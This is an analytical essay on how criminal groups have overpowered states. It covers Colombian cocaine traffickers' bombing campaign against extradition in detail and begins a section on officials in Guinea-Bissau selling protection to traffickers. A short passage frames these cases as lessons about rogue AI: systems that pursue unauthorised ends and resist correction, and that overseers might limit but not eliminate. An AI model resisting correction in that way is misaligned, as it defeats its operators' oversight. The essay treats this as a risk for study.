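# When criminal power exceeds the state: Colombia, Guinea-Bissau and Haiti, and what they suggest about rogue AI

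## What it means for criminals to overpower a state

Nearly every country has organised crime, and most states limit it without getting rid of it. Police seize some of the drugs and courts imprison some of the traffickers, which raises the business's costs and keeps it smaller than it would otherwise be. The criminals mostly hide, bribe whom they can and avoid confronting the government. Such arrangements can last for generations, but in three countries they broke down. Colombian cocaine traffickers bombed and kidnapped until a new constitution banned the extradition of Colombians in 1991. In Guinea-Bissau, a small West African country on the cocaine route to Europe, soldiers and politicians sold protection to traffickers. In Haiti, a coalition of gangs overran much of the capital, Port-au-Prince, in 2024.

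These events are very different, and "criminals overpowered the state" describes each only loosely. Identifying what failed in each case requires knowing what normally keeps criminals from overpowering a state.

### The ordinary situation

Criminals govern many neighbourhoods even in countries that nobody would call failed states. *Conceptualizing Criminal Governance* (Lessing 2020) estimates that at least tens of millions of people, and perhaps hundreds of millions, live under some form of criminal rule. In Medellín, Colombia, hundreds of neighbourhood gangs enforce property rights, tax local shops and lend money at high interest. On the outskirts of São Paulo, a prison gang forbids killings it has not authorised and settles disputes through juries of inmates. Another gang took over a neighbourhood in the Brazilian city of João Pessoa and banned crimes against the state's social workers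 so that they would feel safe enough to return.

That last case suggests that the state is still present where gangs rule. Residents still pay taxes, vote and call the police about matters outside the gang's business. State forces can usually enter these districts when they choose, though they may be shot at. Lessing treats this as the main difference between gang rule and rebel rule, because rebels try to build zones the government cannot enter, while gangs operate in pockets surrounded by stronger state power.

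*Criminal Governance in Latin America* (Uribe, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) estimates that between 77 and 101 million people in 18 countries live where criminals keep order or hold down crime. The estimate comes from a 2020 opinion survey of 1,000 to 1,200 people in each country. Interviewers asked whether gangs or other criminal groups operated where the respondent lived and, if so, what the groups did there. Fourteen per cent of all respondents said that local criminals kept order or held down crime, with national figures ranging from 5% to 26%. "Where you live" could mean a neighbourhood or a whole municipality, and anyone who answered for an entire city would have inflated the count. The researchers think undercounting is more likely, partly because interviewers have trouble getting into the areas that gangs control most tightly.

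In the same survey, among places with criminal groups, the groups were more likely to govern where the state was more present, both by residents' own assessment and by objective measures. The usual explanation, that gangs fill a vacuum left by the state, is therefore misleading on average. *Gang rule*, by Blattman, Duncan and colleagues, proposes a mechanism based on Medellín. A gang that keeps its streets orderly and its residents loyal may lose fewer drugs and members to the police, so more policing can give it more reason to govern. The survey alone cannot show that state presence causes gang rule, because a third factor, such as economic growth, could attract both.

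### State capacity and the monopoly of force

Most definitions of the state go back to the sociologist Max Weber, who defined a state as a community that successfully claims "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" in its territory. If that monopoly had to be complete, much of Latin America would have no state. Lessing prefers an older phrase from the economics of crime, a "duopoly of violence", meaning two armed authorities in the same territory. They may fight or collude, and either arrangement can be stable.

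What a state can do about the other armed authority depends on its capacity, which here means what it can enforce rather than what its laws say. The two differ everywhere. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC), a research organisation in Geneva, scores countries from 1 to 10 on their defences against organised crime. In its *Global Organized Crime Index 2025* (2025), the world average is 5.47 for national policies and laws, 4.84 for law enforcement, and 4.42 for courts and prisons. These scores rest on expert judgement, and gaps of half a point or a point are weak evidence, but they fit the expectation that writing a law is easier than enforcing it. Capacity also has a ceiling. Past some number of offenders, a fixed police force no longer deters them, a condition called enforcement saturation.

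Whether criminals can overpower a state depends on the state's strength as well as their own. The same few thousand gunmen might be a serious police problem in one country and a threat to the government in another.

A workable standard has to be lower than Weber's. In these cases, a state contains crime if crime persists but criminals cannot dictate policy, run state institutions or hold territory against the state. Containment breaks down when criminals can do at least one of these.

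The number of killings is a poor guide to whether criminals have overpowered a state. In *The Logic of Violence in Criminal War*, a study of Colombia, Mexico and Brazil, Lessing (2012) counts more than 16,000 homicides in Mexico's drug war in 2011 alone, but much of that killing may have been among traffickers. São Paulo became one of Brazil's safer cities with help from the gang that polices its outskirts. A gang may have more authority in a place like that, even though fewer people die.

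The line between containment and breakdown is not always sharp. Rio de Janeiro's largest drug syndicate dominated Complexo do Alemão, an enormous cluster of poor districts, for a generation. A state invasion failed there in 2007, and a much larger one succeeded in 2010. Between those invasions, it seems fair to say that containment had broken down over territory in that part of Rio, while the Brazilian state as a whole was in no danger. Any claim of breakdown must therefore specify a place and a scale.

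### Three kinds of breakdown

Criminals can force a state to change its policy. The government keeps its ministries and its land, but it adopts or drops a law because of violence. Colombia fits this category, since its traffickers wanted an end to extradition to the United States and got it. This kind of breakdown is hard to prove because governments change laws for many reasons, and a bombing campaign that comes before a change in the law did not necessarily cause it. Colombia also partly fits the other categories. Its traffickers tried electoral politics before the worst of the violence, and they bribed and threatened police and judges throughout, so they damaged institutions as well as the law.

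Criminals and officials can also merge without either side defeating the other. Officials come to run the illegal business, or take so large a share of it that their institution serves the trade. In Guinea-Bissau, a protection network of officials and intermediaries sold traffickers safe passage, and it reached high into the army and the political class. This case fits the title "criminals overpower a state" least well, because the armed men were already part of the state and the foreign traffickers were more like their customers than their conquerors. Whether all this made the country a "narco-state", a state whose institutions serve drug traffickers, is disputed.

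Merging is also the kind whose start is hardest to date, because a milder version of it is widespread. Of the five types of criminal actor that GI-TOC scores, officials who use their position for crime have the highest world average, at 6.04, ahead of foreign groups (5.68) and loose criminal networks (5.67). Mafia-style groups, which most people picture first, come last at 3.95. A customs officer taking bribes does not amount to breakdown. Criminal business must direct the institution, and informed people will disagree about when that begins. Governments can also control criminals. GI-TOC's *Prisoners dilemma* (2026) argues that governments increasingly use criminal groups as instruments of state power, while granting that states have worked with criminals throughout history. A government that hires smugglers for its own purposes has not been overpowered by them, even if the two situations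 look the same to an outsider.

The third possibility is that criminals take territory or infrastructure, such as ports, roads and fuel depots, and keep the state out. The test is whether state forces can enter and stay. In Haiti in 2024, they could not do so in much of Port-au-Prince, where Viv Ansanm ("Living Together"), a coalition of two formerly rival gang alliances, had attacked jointly. Yet Haiti's gangs had grown with the help of political sponsors, so the case at first resembles a merger, until the gangs outgrow their sponsors. The coalition also made a political demand, the prime minister's removal. And the Haitian state had so little capacity beforehand that its collapse is as much evidence of its own weakness as of the gangs' strength.

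One could object that the categories are useless if every case fits them badly. I would argue the opposite if the three countries shared one process, but they do not.

 The categories name what each state lost, and a state can lose more than one thing at a time.

### Lobbying, corruption and conquest

Insurgents fight for conquest, meaning they want to take over the government or break away from it, and they have a reasonable chance of winning at least a formal concession of territory. Drug cartels want neither, and Lessing argues that they attack the state to constrain it, or change what it does to them, which they can do at two levels.

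Violent lobbying is violence meant to change laws or policy by pressuring political leaders. It includes car bombs, assassinations and the kidnapping of prominent people, often alongside direct negotiation. Violent corruption is aimed at lower-level officials, using violence or threats to make police, judges and others accept bribes and stop enforcing the law. Pablo Escobar, the best-known of the Medellín traffickers, gave it its slogan, *plata o plomo* (silver or lead), meaning a bribe or a bullet. His cartel used both strategies at once. Across Colombia, Mexico and Rio, Lessing finds that violent corruption came earlier and was more consistent, although the bombings used in violent lobbying drew more attention.

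The scheme fits Colombia best, as expected, since it was based partly on Colombia. Traffickers in Guinea-Bissau had less need for threats because officials were willing to take bribes. Haiti's gangs held territory in a way that looks more like insurgency, though this does not prove that they wanted to govern the country. Motives are hard to judge from outside, since some rebel armies have drifted into the drug trade and some cartels have claimed political goals.

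### Why most traffickers avoid open war

A trafficker who attacks the state usually gets more repression in return. Hiding and paying bribes cost money, but they draw less attention, and the business survives. In Lessing's account, violent lobbying also depends on two conditions. There must be an open policy question on which leaders might plausibly give way. The cartels must also be able to cooperate, because a change in the law benefits every trafficker, including those who took no risks for it, so each would rather let the others do the fighting. Both conditions held in Colombia, where extradition stayed an open question for about a decade and the cartels were at first united. In Mexico, the cartels were fighting one another, and President Felipe Calderón had committed himself so publicly to his crackdown that he could hardly back down.

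Violent corruption has a different logic, which Lessing models as bargaining. As a made-up example, suppose that arrest would cost a trafficker $100,000, and that a corrupt officer who catches him settles for a bribe of half that. If a crackdown doubles the cost of arrest, the officer can hold out for about $100,000. The trafficker can pay, or he can threaten to kill the officer unless he takes less. The threat lowers the bribe by making refusal worse for the officer. Violence against police invites retaliation, but if the state is already cracking down on every cartel as hard as it can, a cartel that turns violent has little more to lose.

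A crackdown can therefore produce the violence it was supposed to stop. Calderón sent the army against all the cartels in December 2006, and in 2011 there were some 600 attacks on Mexican troops. In Rio the state announced its occupations in advance and put reducing violence ahead of ending the drug trade, and traffickers fled the first dozen occupations rather than fight. Lessing attributes the contrast to conditional repression, a policy of hitting groups harder when they use violence, which gives them a reason to hold back. Three settings cannot establish this on their own, and Rio's calm did not last, as the programme later decayed and the gangs regained ground. It is safer to say only that traffickers respond to the consequences they expect from violence, and that at most times and in most places those consequences have kept them from open war. Any explanation of why a cartel goes to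 war with a state, or a gang seizes a capital, has to identify what changed that calculation.

These cases are also relevant to people concerned with rogue AI, meaning AI systems that pursue ends their developers and operators did not authorise and that resist correction. If such systems appear, the people responsible for stopping them may be able to limit but not eliminate them, as with police forces and organised crime.

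## Colombia: the bombing campaign against extradition

In the 1980s, Colombia's government and its cocaine traffickers fought over whether Colombians could be extradited to the United States for trial. The traffickers' side of the fight became the longest campaign of violent lobbying on record. In 1991 they won a constitutional ban on extradition that lasted six years.

### Why traffickers feared American courts

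A rich trafficker had several ways to avoid conviction in Colombian courts. In 1976, when Pablo Escobar still carried his own cocaine, police arrested him with 86 pounds of it. According to the news agency UPI (1991), the case passed through nine judges, none of whom wanted it. Gunmen killed the two officers who had made the arrest, and Escobar never stood trial.

Methods like these work only on people the traffickers can reach. Escobar's people could find out where a judge in Medellín lived and what would tempt or frighten him, but a federal judge in Miami was much harder to get at. American courts also gave traffickers life sentences, while the maximum in Colombia was 30 years, as the Los Angeles Times noted in *Colombia Drug Lord Surrenders* (1991). Guards in Colombian prisons also took bribes.

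Extradition could therefore make years of spending on police, judges and politicians worthless. *Extradition and International Cooperation* (Edmonds-Poli and Shirk, 2025) points out that it was one of the few serious threats to the biggest traffickers. Even infrequent extraditions were enough to frighten them.

The extradition treaty that Colombia and the United States signed in Washington on 14 September 1979 covered each country's own citizens, unlike their earlier agreements from 1888 and 1941. Many Colombians disliked it years before the bombing campaign began. In the debate over ratification, opponents called it a surrender of sovereignty, and some thought it unconstitutional. The Colombian Congress still approved it in October 1980. President Julio César Turbay was abroad when the law came up for signature, so one of his ministers signed it on 3 November, which became important six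 years later.

The treaty took effect in March 1982, but Belisario Betancur, who became president that August, would not use it. In 1983 he refused to hand over 23 alleged traffickers and said Colombia should try them at home. At that point the traffickers were avoiding extradition without using violence.

### Escobar's seat in Congress and the murder of Lara Bonilla

By then the traffickers had learned to act together. The M-19, a left-wing guerrilla movement, had been kidnapping them and their relatives for ransom. In November 1981 traffickers from across the country met, as many as 200 of them by some accounts, and agreed to pool money, gunmen and weapons in a group they named *Muerte a Secuestradores* (MAS), "Death to Kidnappers". MAS worked covertly with army and police units and captured, tortured and murdered dozens, perhaps hundreds, of M-19 members and associates. The guerrillas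 gave up kidnapping traffickers. Lessing thinks the episode gave the traffickers a sense of common interest and made Escobar their military leader, since the others now paid him for protection. It may also have persuaded Escobar that fighting was the best answer to anyone who put pressure on him.

Escobar tried politics first. He had been paying for football grounds and housing in the slums of Medellín, and in 1982 he joined the congressional list of a local politician, Jairo Ortega. The list belonged to New Liberalism, a reform movement under Luis Carlos Galán that campaigned against "hot money", the drug profits flowing into elections. Galán and his ally Rodrigo Lara Bonilla publicly expelled Escobar and Ortega, who then ran under another Liberal faction. Ortega won, and Escobar became his alternate, entitled to sit when Ortega was absent.

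Escobar's seat in Congress exposed him to scrutiny. Betancur made Lara Bonilla his justice minister, and Lara Bonilla began investigating drug money in politics. Ortega then accused the minister in Congress of having taken a trafficker's cheque. According to *Colombia*, Rubio's chapter on drug money in the country's elections, Escobar had set the cheque up as a trap. The trap failed, and Lara Bonilla publicly named Escobar as a trafficker. The newspaper *El Espectador* reprinted its report of Escobar's 1976 arrest. By late 1983 Escobar had lost his parliamentary immunity and his political career.

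In March 1984 police raided Tranquilandia, a cocaine-processing complex in the jungle, and seized 14 tonnes of the drug, the largest haul anywhere until then. On 30 April gunmen on a motorcycle killed Lara Bonilla in Bogotá. Betancur declared a state of siege, which gave him emergency powers, and announced at the funeral that he would extradite traffickers after all. Escobar and several partners fled to Panama for a while.

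Lessing suggests that the murder was meant to remove an official who enforced the law and refused bribes. The law itself already suited Escobar in early 1984. On this reading, the killing belongs with the threats and bribes that Escobar had used on judges since the 1970s. It was a terrible way to stop extradition, because it persuaded President Betancur to drop his opposition to extradition. The campaign to change the law came after Betancur changed his mind.

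### Judges and the treaty, 1984–88

Escobar and his partners called themselves the Extraditables and fought extradition under the motto "Better a tomb in Colombia than a jail in the United States." They presented extradition as an insult to the nation, a view many law-abiding Colombians shared. They also threatened to kill ten judges for every suspect extradited, according to UCDP's *Medellín Cartel*, an entry in a Swedish university's database of armed conflicts.

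In July 1985, gunmen killed Tulio Castro Gil, the judge who had indicted Escobar for the minister's murder. That November, M-19 guerrillas stormed the Palace of Justice in Bogotá, where the Supreme Court sat. The army counterattacked, and around 120 people died, including many of the country's senior judges. Case files on pending extraditions burned. Some Colombians have claimed ever since that Escobar paid for the attack, but Edmonds-Poli and Shirk find little concrete evidence that he did, and the M-19 had its own political reasons for attacking.

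A year later, the court had new members in place of the dead. On 12 December 1986 it ruled unanimously that the law ratifying the treaty was invalid because a minister had signed it in the president's place, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Supreme Court of Colombia Halts Extradition of Drug Suspects to U.S.* (1986). The new president, Virgilio Barco, tried to keep the treaty in force and failed.

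It is hard to say how much fear influenced the ruling. The legal scholar Luz Nagle has argued that fear decided it, not law, since the cartels killed or drove abroad those they could not bribe. The judges had good reason to be afraid. But the defect in the signature was real, and lawyers had been challenging the treaty since the early 1980s, so the court could have reached the same judgment on legal grounds alone.

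The killings went on before and after the ruling. The victims included Jaime Ramírez, a former head of the anti-narcotics police, in November 1986; Guillermo Cano, the editor of *El Espectador*, in December 1986; and Carlos Mauro Hoyos, the attorney general, in January 1988. Investigators accused Escobar of ordering all three murders. The ruling gave him what he wanted on the treaty, at least for the time being, but he kept fighting everyone who might enforce the law against him.

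### "Total war", 1989–90

By 1989 Galán had rejoined the Liberal Party and was the favourite to win the 1990 presidential election. He wanted to restore extradition. On 18 August 1989 gunmen shot him dead at a campaign rally. Barco responded that day by using his emergency powers to decree that extradition could go ahead without a treaty, and the Supreme Court let the practice stand.

On 23 August the Extraditables declared "total war" on the government and on the judges and journalists they blamed for persecuting them. At least 150 bombs went off in roughly the next two months, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Colombia Drug Lords Find Fugitive Life Erodes Power*. The bombs killed ten people, four of them employees of a newspaper in Bucaramanga. So few deaths from so many bombs suggest that the bombers mostly wanted to frighten people at this stage.

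On 27 November a bomb destroyed an Avianca airliner soon after it left Bogotá. Newspapers reported 107 dead, the number of people on board. The usual figure of 110 includes three people on the ground. The bombers meant to kill César Gaviria, who had taken over Galán's candidacy, but he was not on the plane. On 6 December a truck bomb at the Bogotá headquarters of DAS, the security and intelligence service, killed dozens more.

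Lessing attributes the killings of some 30 judges and more than 400 police officers to Escobar over the whole conflict, from 1984 to 1993. In 1991, UPI reported the Colombian police's figure of nearly 1,000 assassinations in eight years. These totals are rough, and Escobar was not behind every political killing in Colombia. Gunmen murdered two left-wing presidential candidates in early 1990, most likely on the orders of right-wing paramilitary leaders.

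The state responded more forcefully than it had before. Security forces raided ranches, flats and offices and seized hundreds of aircraft and cars, and police killed Gonzalo Rodríguez Gacha, Escobar's most violent partner. Colombia extradited 49 traffickers after Galán's murder, according to the Los Angeles Times. Edmonds-Poli and Shirk cite only about two dozen Colombian nationals for the whole period from 1987 to 1991, but the two figures may not cover the same people.

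The traffickers kept asking for talks during the bombing campaign. In August 1989 Escobar told a French newspaper that he would hand over property and aircraft in return for a place in legal society, and Rodríguez Gacha told a Colombian journalist that they would leave the drug business in return for an amnesty. Barco refused in public, although Lessing writes that the two sides were negotiating in secret. That October Rodrigo Losada, a political scientist in Bogotá, predicted that the country could tolerate bombings at the current level for a long time, but that the government might give in if the traffickers attacked the country's most prominent figures, for instance by killing a former president.

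### How the state gave way

The Extraditables kidnapped a former president's daughter. In July 1990, just before Gaviria became president, they declared a truce. Gaviria used the pause to separate two problems that Barco had treated as one. He argued that drug trafficking was an international problem that Colombia could not solve alone, whereas drug terrorism was Colombia's own and had to stop. In September he issued a decree offering traffickers a trial in Colombia if they surrendered and confessed. Those who also gave up their profits and informed on associates could have their sentences cut by up to half. Colombians called the policy *sometimiento*, or submission to justice.

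Around the same time, Escobar's men abducted a group of journalists that included Diana Turbay, whose father had been president when Colombia signed the treaty. More kidnappings followed, including that of an editor at *El Tiempo*, the leading daily. The Los Angeles Times described the kidnappings as a response to the decree, meant to soften its terms. Lessing, following Gaviria's adviser Rafael Pardo, doubts this and thinks Escobar had probably begun them before he knew what the government would offer. Either way, the hostages gave Escobar leverage. They came from Bogotá's small political and media elite, and their relatives and friends, including two former presidents, lobbied Gaviria to make concessions.

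The government said throughout that there was nothing to negotiate, but it changed its offer several times over about nine months. It added guarantees of due process and human rights for those who surrendered. Then it dropped the demand for a full confession, so that admitting one crime was enough to avoid extradition. The three Ochoa brothers, Escobar's longtime partners, gave themselves up on those terms. The remaining issues mostly concerned Escobar's own safety and comfort. Officials let him serve his time in a specially prepared jail at Envigado, his home suburb, where the friendly local authorities controlled the choice of guards and the army and police had to stay outside the fence. Two of the hostages died before the last captives went free on 20 May 1991.

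Escobar still had a reason to wait, because the decree depended on the old constitution, which was due to expire on 5 July. Colombians had elected a Constituent Assembly in December 1990 to write a new one, and if the new text permitted extradition, a later government could send him to the United States.

On 19 June 1991 the Assembly voted by secret ballot to prohibit the extradition of native-born Colombians, by 51 to 13 with five abstentions and four delegates absent. Within hours a helicopter carrying Rafael García Herreros, an elderly priest who had acted as go-between, picked Escobar up in the countryside and took him to the jail at Envigado. Two weeks later the cartel announced that it was dismantling its "entire military organization" because of the ban. The Los Angeles Times reported the announcement under the headline *Drug Cartel Renounces Terrorism*.

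Containment had broken down over policy. A criminal group had used violence to help obtain a change in the constitution, and it said so.

### Bombs, bribes and public opinion

Escobar's surrender on the day of the vote shows that he was waiting for the ban and that officials knew he was. But it does not explain why 51 delegates voted as they did, so the bombs did not necessarily produce the vote.

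Many of the delegates may have agreed with the public. A poll taken shortly before the final vote found that 82% of Colombians opposed extradition, according to *Jailing a Feared Narco-Terrorist Won't End Narco-Trafficking*, a newspaper commentary by Rodriguez from the weeks before the surrender. Of the delegates who voted for or against the ban, 80% backed it, so the Assembly was about as opposed to extradition as the country was. Some of that opposition had nothing to do with Escobar. The sovereignty argument dated from the 1980 ratification debate, and many Colombians thought it wrong that their countrymen were serving life sentences abroad that no Colombian court could impose. But people also told pollsters that extradition had caused the surge in terrorism. Those who opposed it for that reason were responding to the bombs, and a poll cannot separate them from the nationalists.

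Bribery is plausible but unproven. The American ambassador said that intimidation and bribes had prevented a free debate, and Rubio mentions allegations that the Cali cartel, Medellín's main rival, bought delegates. Cali's leaders stood to gain, since a constitutional ban would protect them as fully as it protected Escobar, at no risk to themselves. But depending on the majority required, defeating the ban would have taken between 15 and 19 of the 51 delegates who voted for it, so money alone could have decided the matter only if the cartels had bought that many delegates who would otherwise have voted no. A secret ballot also makes it hard to check whether a bribed or threatened delegate voted as told, but it gave no protection against the threat of more bombs in the street if the Assembly rejected the ban.

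The effect of violence is easier to see in Gaviria's decrees. He and Barco both considered extradition an essential weapon, yet Gaviria offered not to use it against traffickers who surrendered, and he made the offer more generous while Escobar was holding hostages. Edmonds-Poli and Shirk write that the whole constitution was drafted amid threats and messages that amounted to informal negotiation. They add that defying Washington seemed to carry little risk, because four months before the ban took effect the United States had promised Colombia $41 million in anti-narcotics aid.

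The ban on extradition probably had several causes. Extradition was unpopular enough that an elected assembly might have banned it even without the violence. Six years of killing made the issue urgent and wore down the officials who would otherwise have defended the policy. If delegates took money from the Cali cartel, it probably added votes to an existing majority.

### Why Medellín fought and Cali stayed quiet

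The Medellín and Cali cartels both sold cocaine to the United States and faced the same extradition treaty. Cali bribed officials on a grand scale but, unlike Medellín, never waged war on the government. In *Colombia*, a chapter of his book on cartel wars, Lessing (2017) argues that this difference came largely from how the state distributed punishment.

Lessing calls the crackdown of 1983 to 1986 unconditional because the state went after traffickers as a class, whether or not they had attacked anyone. *Making Peace in Drug Wars* (2017) stresses that Lara Bonilla's offensive targeted corruption at a time when the cartels were sharing a booming market in peace. Traffickers who avoided violence were treated no more leniently for it, and the cartels, then united under Medellín's leadership, became steadily more violent.

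From 1987 the state concentrated on Medellín because Medellín was attacking it, so Cali now had something to lose by joining the attacks. In October 1989 a Bogotá newspaper editor told the Los Angeles Times that the government was at war with Escobar and Rodríguez Gacha and that he had not seen any war against the others. Besides keeping quiet, Cali's leaders attacked Medellín in 1988 and later helped the state destroy it.

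But under the new approach, the police would hunt Escobar himself for what he had already done, no matter how he behaved next. Lessing argues that *sometimiento* changed this by promising gentler treatment in return for good conduct from then on, and that the promise was believable because Gaviria made it openly and by decree. *Making Peace In Drug Wars*, a review of Lessing's book on the website CLCJ Books, also contrasts this openness with earlier governments' attempts at secret deals, which a later official could deny.

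Suppose, as an invented example, that a cartel would earn $100 million a year if the state left it alone. Attacking officials brings it $20 million, because frightened judges drop cases and frightened police settle for smaller bribes. The gunmen and explosives cost $5 million, so the cartel nets $15 million from violence. Ordinary policing costs it $20 million a year in lost drugs and arrested staff, and a full crackdown costs it $50 million.

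If the state applies the full crackdown to every cartel, a quiet cartel keeps 100 − 50 = $50 million, while a violent one keeps 100 − 50 + 15 = $65 million, so violence is more profitable. If the state saves the full crackdown for cartels that attack it, a violent cartel still keeps $65 million, but a quiet one keeps 100 − 20 = $80 million, so a cartel earns more by staying quiet. The table applies these made-up numbers to each period in Lessing's account.

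| Period and cartel | Cost of repression if quiet | Cost of repression if violent | Left if quiet | Left if violent | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1983–86, all cartels | 50 | 50 | 50 | 65 | Violence |
| 1987–90, Cali | 20 | 50 | 80 | 65 | Restraint |
| 1987–90, Medellín | 50 | 50 | 50 | 65 | Violence |
| 1990–91, Medellín under *sometimiento* | 20 | 50 | 80 | 65 | Restraint |

*Illustration only; all figures in millions of invented dollars a year.*

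The harshest punishment is the same in every row. A cartel's choice depends on how much more the state punishes violent cartels than quiet ones, and it will stay quiet only if that gap is larger than the $15 million that violence is worth. A tougher crackdown on every cartel does not widen the gap. If it costs each cartel $70 million, a quiet one keeps $30 million and a violent one keeps $45 million, so violence is still more profitable. *The Logic of Violence in Drug Wars* (Lessing, 2013) shows that a crackdown also drives up the bribes that threats are meant to hold down, so it may even make violence more attractive.

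The example also shows why extradition was such a dangerous issue. If a cartel believed that bombing could end extradition for good, violence might be worth $40 million to it instead of $15 million. A gap of $30 million would then be too small to keep the cartel from fighting, even though the state rewarded restraint.

Lessing was less certain about the early years when he first wrote about them, in a 2012 study. He observed that Betancur turned to extradition straight after the murder of his minister, which looks like a state punishing violence. The two readings are compatible if the murder led the state to punish all traffickers more harshly, including those who had no part in it. But an argument that can treat the same crackdown as conditional in one respect and unconditional in another is difficult to test against a single country.

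### Other explanations

Andrés López Restrepo, a Colombian scholar whom Lessing discusses, thinks the traffickers learned from the guerrillas. In the early 1980s Betancur offered generous peace terms to insurgents whom the army had recently been trying to destroy. A trafficker could conclude that the state negotiates with enemies it cannot beat, and that he could get an amnesty by becoming one of them. If so, repression was conditional in the wrong direction, since those who fought hardest could expect the best terms. Escobar's treatment in 1991 did little to discourage this idea. Two days after Escobar entered his jail, thousands of inmates in 11 cities went on hunger strike for the same conditions, and one asked what atrocity they would have to commit to get them, as Deseret News reported in *No. 2 leader in Medellin cartel turns himself in*.

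This account explains why Escobar escalated after Galán's murder even as the state closed in on him, which the arithmetic above does not. He may have expected the government to tire before he did. Both explanations can be true, because a cartel weighs its current losses against what it hopes to win later.

Rafael Pardo objected that the order of events doesn't seem to fit the claim that extradition caused the violence. Much of the killing took place between 1986 and 1989, when there was no working treaty, and the government revived extradition each time in response to a murder. Lessing replies that Escobar had Galán killed because Galán had promised to bring extradition back, so the threat of it mattered even when the law was dormant. He accepts the rest of the objection but argues that Escobar used violent corruption as well as violent lobbying, and that no court ruling could end his need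 to deter police officers and judges from acting against him. That would explain why Escobar had hundreds of police officers killed in Medellín after 1989, when they were hunting him.

Medellín and Cali may also have differed because of the men who ran them. Rubio distinguishes traffickers with political ambitions from those who only wanted to do business, and he traces Escobar's interest in politics to his youth. Cali's leaders owned a chain of pharmacies and avoided public life. Escobar was also vindictive. Galán and Lara Bonilla had both humiliated him in public before he had them killed.

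Character probably explains much about who started the war. It explains the timing less well, because Escobar was the same man in 1990 as in 1991, yet the bombings and kidnappings stopped when the terms changed and resumed when the terms broke down. That pattern is the best evidence for Lessing's view, though it comes from only one cartel. Escobar also did not become peaceful in general. Lessing notes that Escobar maintained his network of paid officials and hired killers from inside prison.

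Some American officials later concluded from Colombia that breaking up big cartels brings peace, because the smaller groups that followed Medellín were less violent towards the state. *Bribes and bullets* (Lessing, 2017) cites the counterexample of Mexico, where the government also broke up large cartels but the many small ones that replaced them were just as violent.

### La Catedral, Los Pepes and the return of extradition

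The jail at Envigado, known as La Catedral, stood on a hill above Medellín. Escobar's cell covered about 1,000 square feet and had a walk-in closet and a view of the valley. He ran his business from the jail for a year, and the government tolerated this until he had a disloyal associate brought there and murdered. When officials tried to move him somewhere more secure in July 1992, he walked out.

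The government then withdrew its offer. The state would again pursue Escobar whatever he did, and he went back to bombing. In 1993 he threatened to renew the "total war", saying that police persecution left him no alternative.

Escobar had fewer allies this time. A group calling itself Los Pepes, short for "People Persecuted by Pablo Escobar", began killing anyone who still worked with him. Its members came mostly from the Cali cartel and his other enemies, and they operated alongside the state's search force, which had American help. Police killed Escobar in Medellín on 2 December 1993. But remnants of Los Pepes helped to form the United Self-Defence Forces of Colombia, a paramilitary organisation that terrorised civilians and infiltrated the state for years afterwards.

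Escobar's defeat did not reduce the cocaine trade either. The Cali cartel took over much of the market and kept buying influence quietly, until a scandal over its contributions to Ernesto Samper's 1994 presidential campaign forced Samper to turn on its leaders. The United States responded to the scandal by declaring Colombia an unreliable partner in the drug war in 1996 and 1997, which cut off most economic aid and raised the prospect of trade sanctions.

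Under that pressure Samper asked Congress to lift the ban. On 25 November 1997 the lower house voted 119 to 38 to give final approval to a version that spared traffickers already in jail, among them Cali's leaders, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Colombia OKs Weak Extradition Law*. Edmonds-Poli and Shirk report that by then most Colombians had come to favour extradition, out of anger and exhaustion after years of violence. Fear of Escobar may have sustained some of the earlier opposition, although the threat to exports had also given business leaders a new reason to want the ban lifted.

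The Colombian state had lost on one law, extradition, for six years. During the worst of the violence it still held elections for president and for an assembly to rewrite the constitution, and in 1991 its new anonymous judges convicted 38 of the first 50 defendants they judged. Between 1997 and March 2023 Colombia sent 2,789 people to the United States for trial, more than any other country did.

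## Guinea-Bissau: soldiers and politicians who sold protection to traffickers

In Guinea-Bissau, the president, a few ministers and senior military officers were best placed to stop cocaine trafficking, and there is good reason to think that in the 2000s they let the drug through for a fee. Colombia's traffickers had used bombings to change the law because the state could still punish them, but traffickers in Guinea-Bissau had no need to. Containment of criminal power broke down inside state institutions, and observers still disagree about how far the breakdown went and whether cocaine caused it.

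Much of what outsiders know about the early years comes from Mark Shaw, a researcher on organised crime who repeatedly visited the country between 2003 and 2014. He draws on more than 100 interviews with officers, politicians, judges, journalists, religious leaders and foreign officials, and he generally sought several sources for each key event. But most of his informants are anonymous, and Bissau, the capital, is a small town where rumours spread. *Cocaine politics in West Africa* (Bird, 2022) adds interviews up to 2022, but it draws heavily on Shaw's work and he advised on it, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

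### The state before cocaine

Guinea-Bissau lies on the Atlantic coast between Senegal and Guinea. It won independence from Portugal in 1974 after a long guerrilla war led by the African Party for the Independence of Guinea and Cape Verde (PAIGC), which then had to build a government almost from nothing. The guerrillas became the army, which gave officers great standing among politicians. Many ageing fighters stayed on in senior ranks because the army was also their living. Bird puts the army's size at two soldiers for every 1,000 inhabitants, well above the figure for neighbouring countries. By the late 1990s, funding crises had begun to turn the army from a fairly solid institution into something closer to a loose militia.

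The government had little money of its own. Its attempts to control farming failed, and imports for the small urban elite ran up foreign debt. In the 1980s foreign lenders pressed for reforms to open up the economy, but these mostly gave the same elite control of more of it, including the cashew trade. Tax revenue has long been around 10% of national income. Leaders who live on aid and export earnings depend less on taxpayers, so they have less reason to build the police, courts and customs service that taxpayers might want. When outside money began to shrink in the late 1990s, Guinea-Bissau's leaders looked for another source.

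Members of Guinea-Bissau's elite sold arms to separatists fighting the Senegalese government in Casamance, just across the northern border. Two officers told Shaw that soldiers and politicians needed the money to pay themselves and their supporters. When the sales became public, President João Bernardo "Nino" Vieira had to accept a parliamentary inquiry and sacked the armed forces chief, Ansumane Mané. It later emerged that Vieira had been deeply involved in the trade himself. Mané refused to go, and most of the army and much of the public took his side. Senegal and Guinea sent troops to rescue the president, but after 11 months of war in 1998 and 1999, Mané won and Vieira fled to Portugal.

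Much of what people later blamed on cocaine had already happened, and the drug could add only a great deal more money. Officials had smuggled goods over a border, a president and his army chief had fallen out over the smuggling, and soldiers had decided who would govern.

### Selling safe passage

Shaw's account rests on an idea from research on mafias, that protection is a product people make and sell. A trafficker cannot sue a partner who cheats him or call the police when someone robs him, so he will pay someone with guns to protect him. In Guinea-Bissau, traffickers mainly wanted assurance that nobody in uniform would seize their cargo, and they bought it from the people who commanded the uniformed forces.

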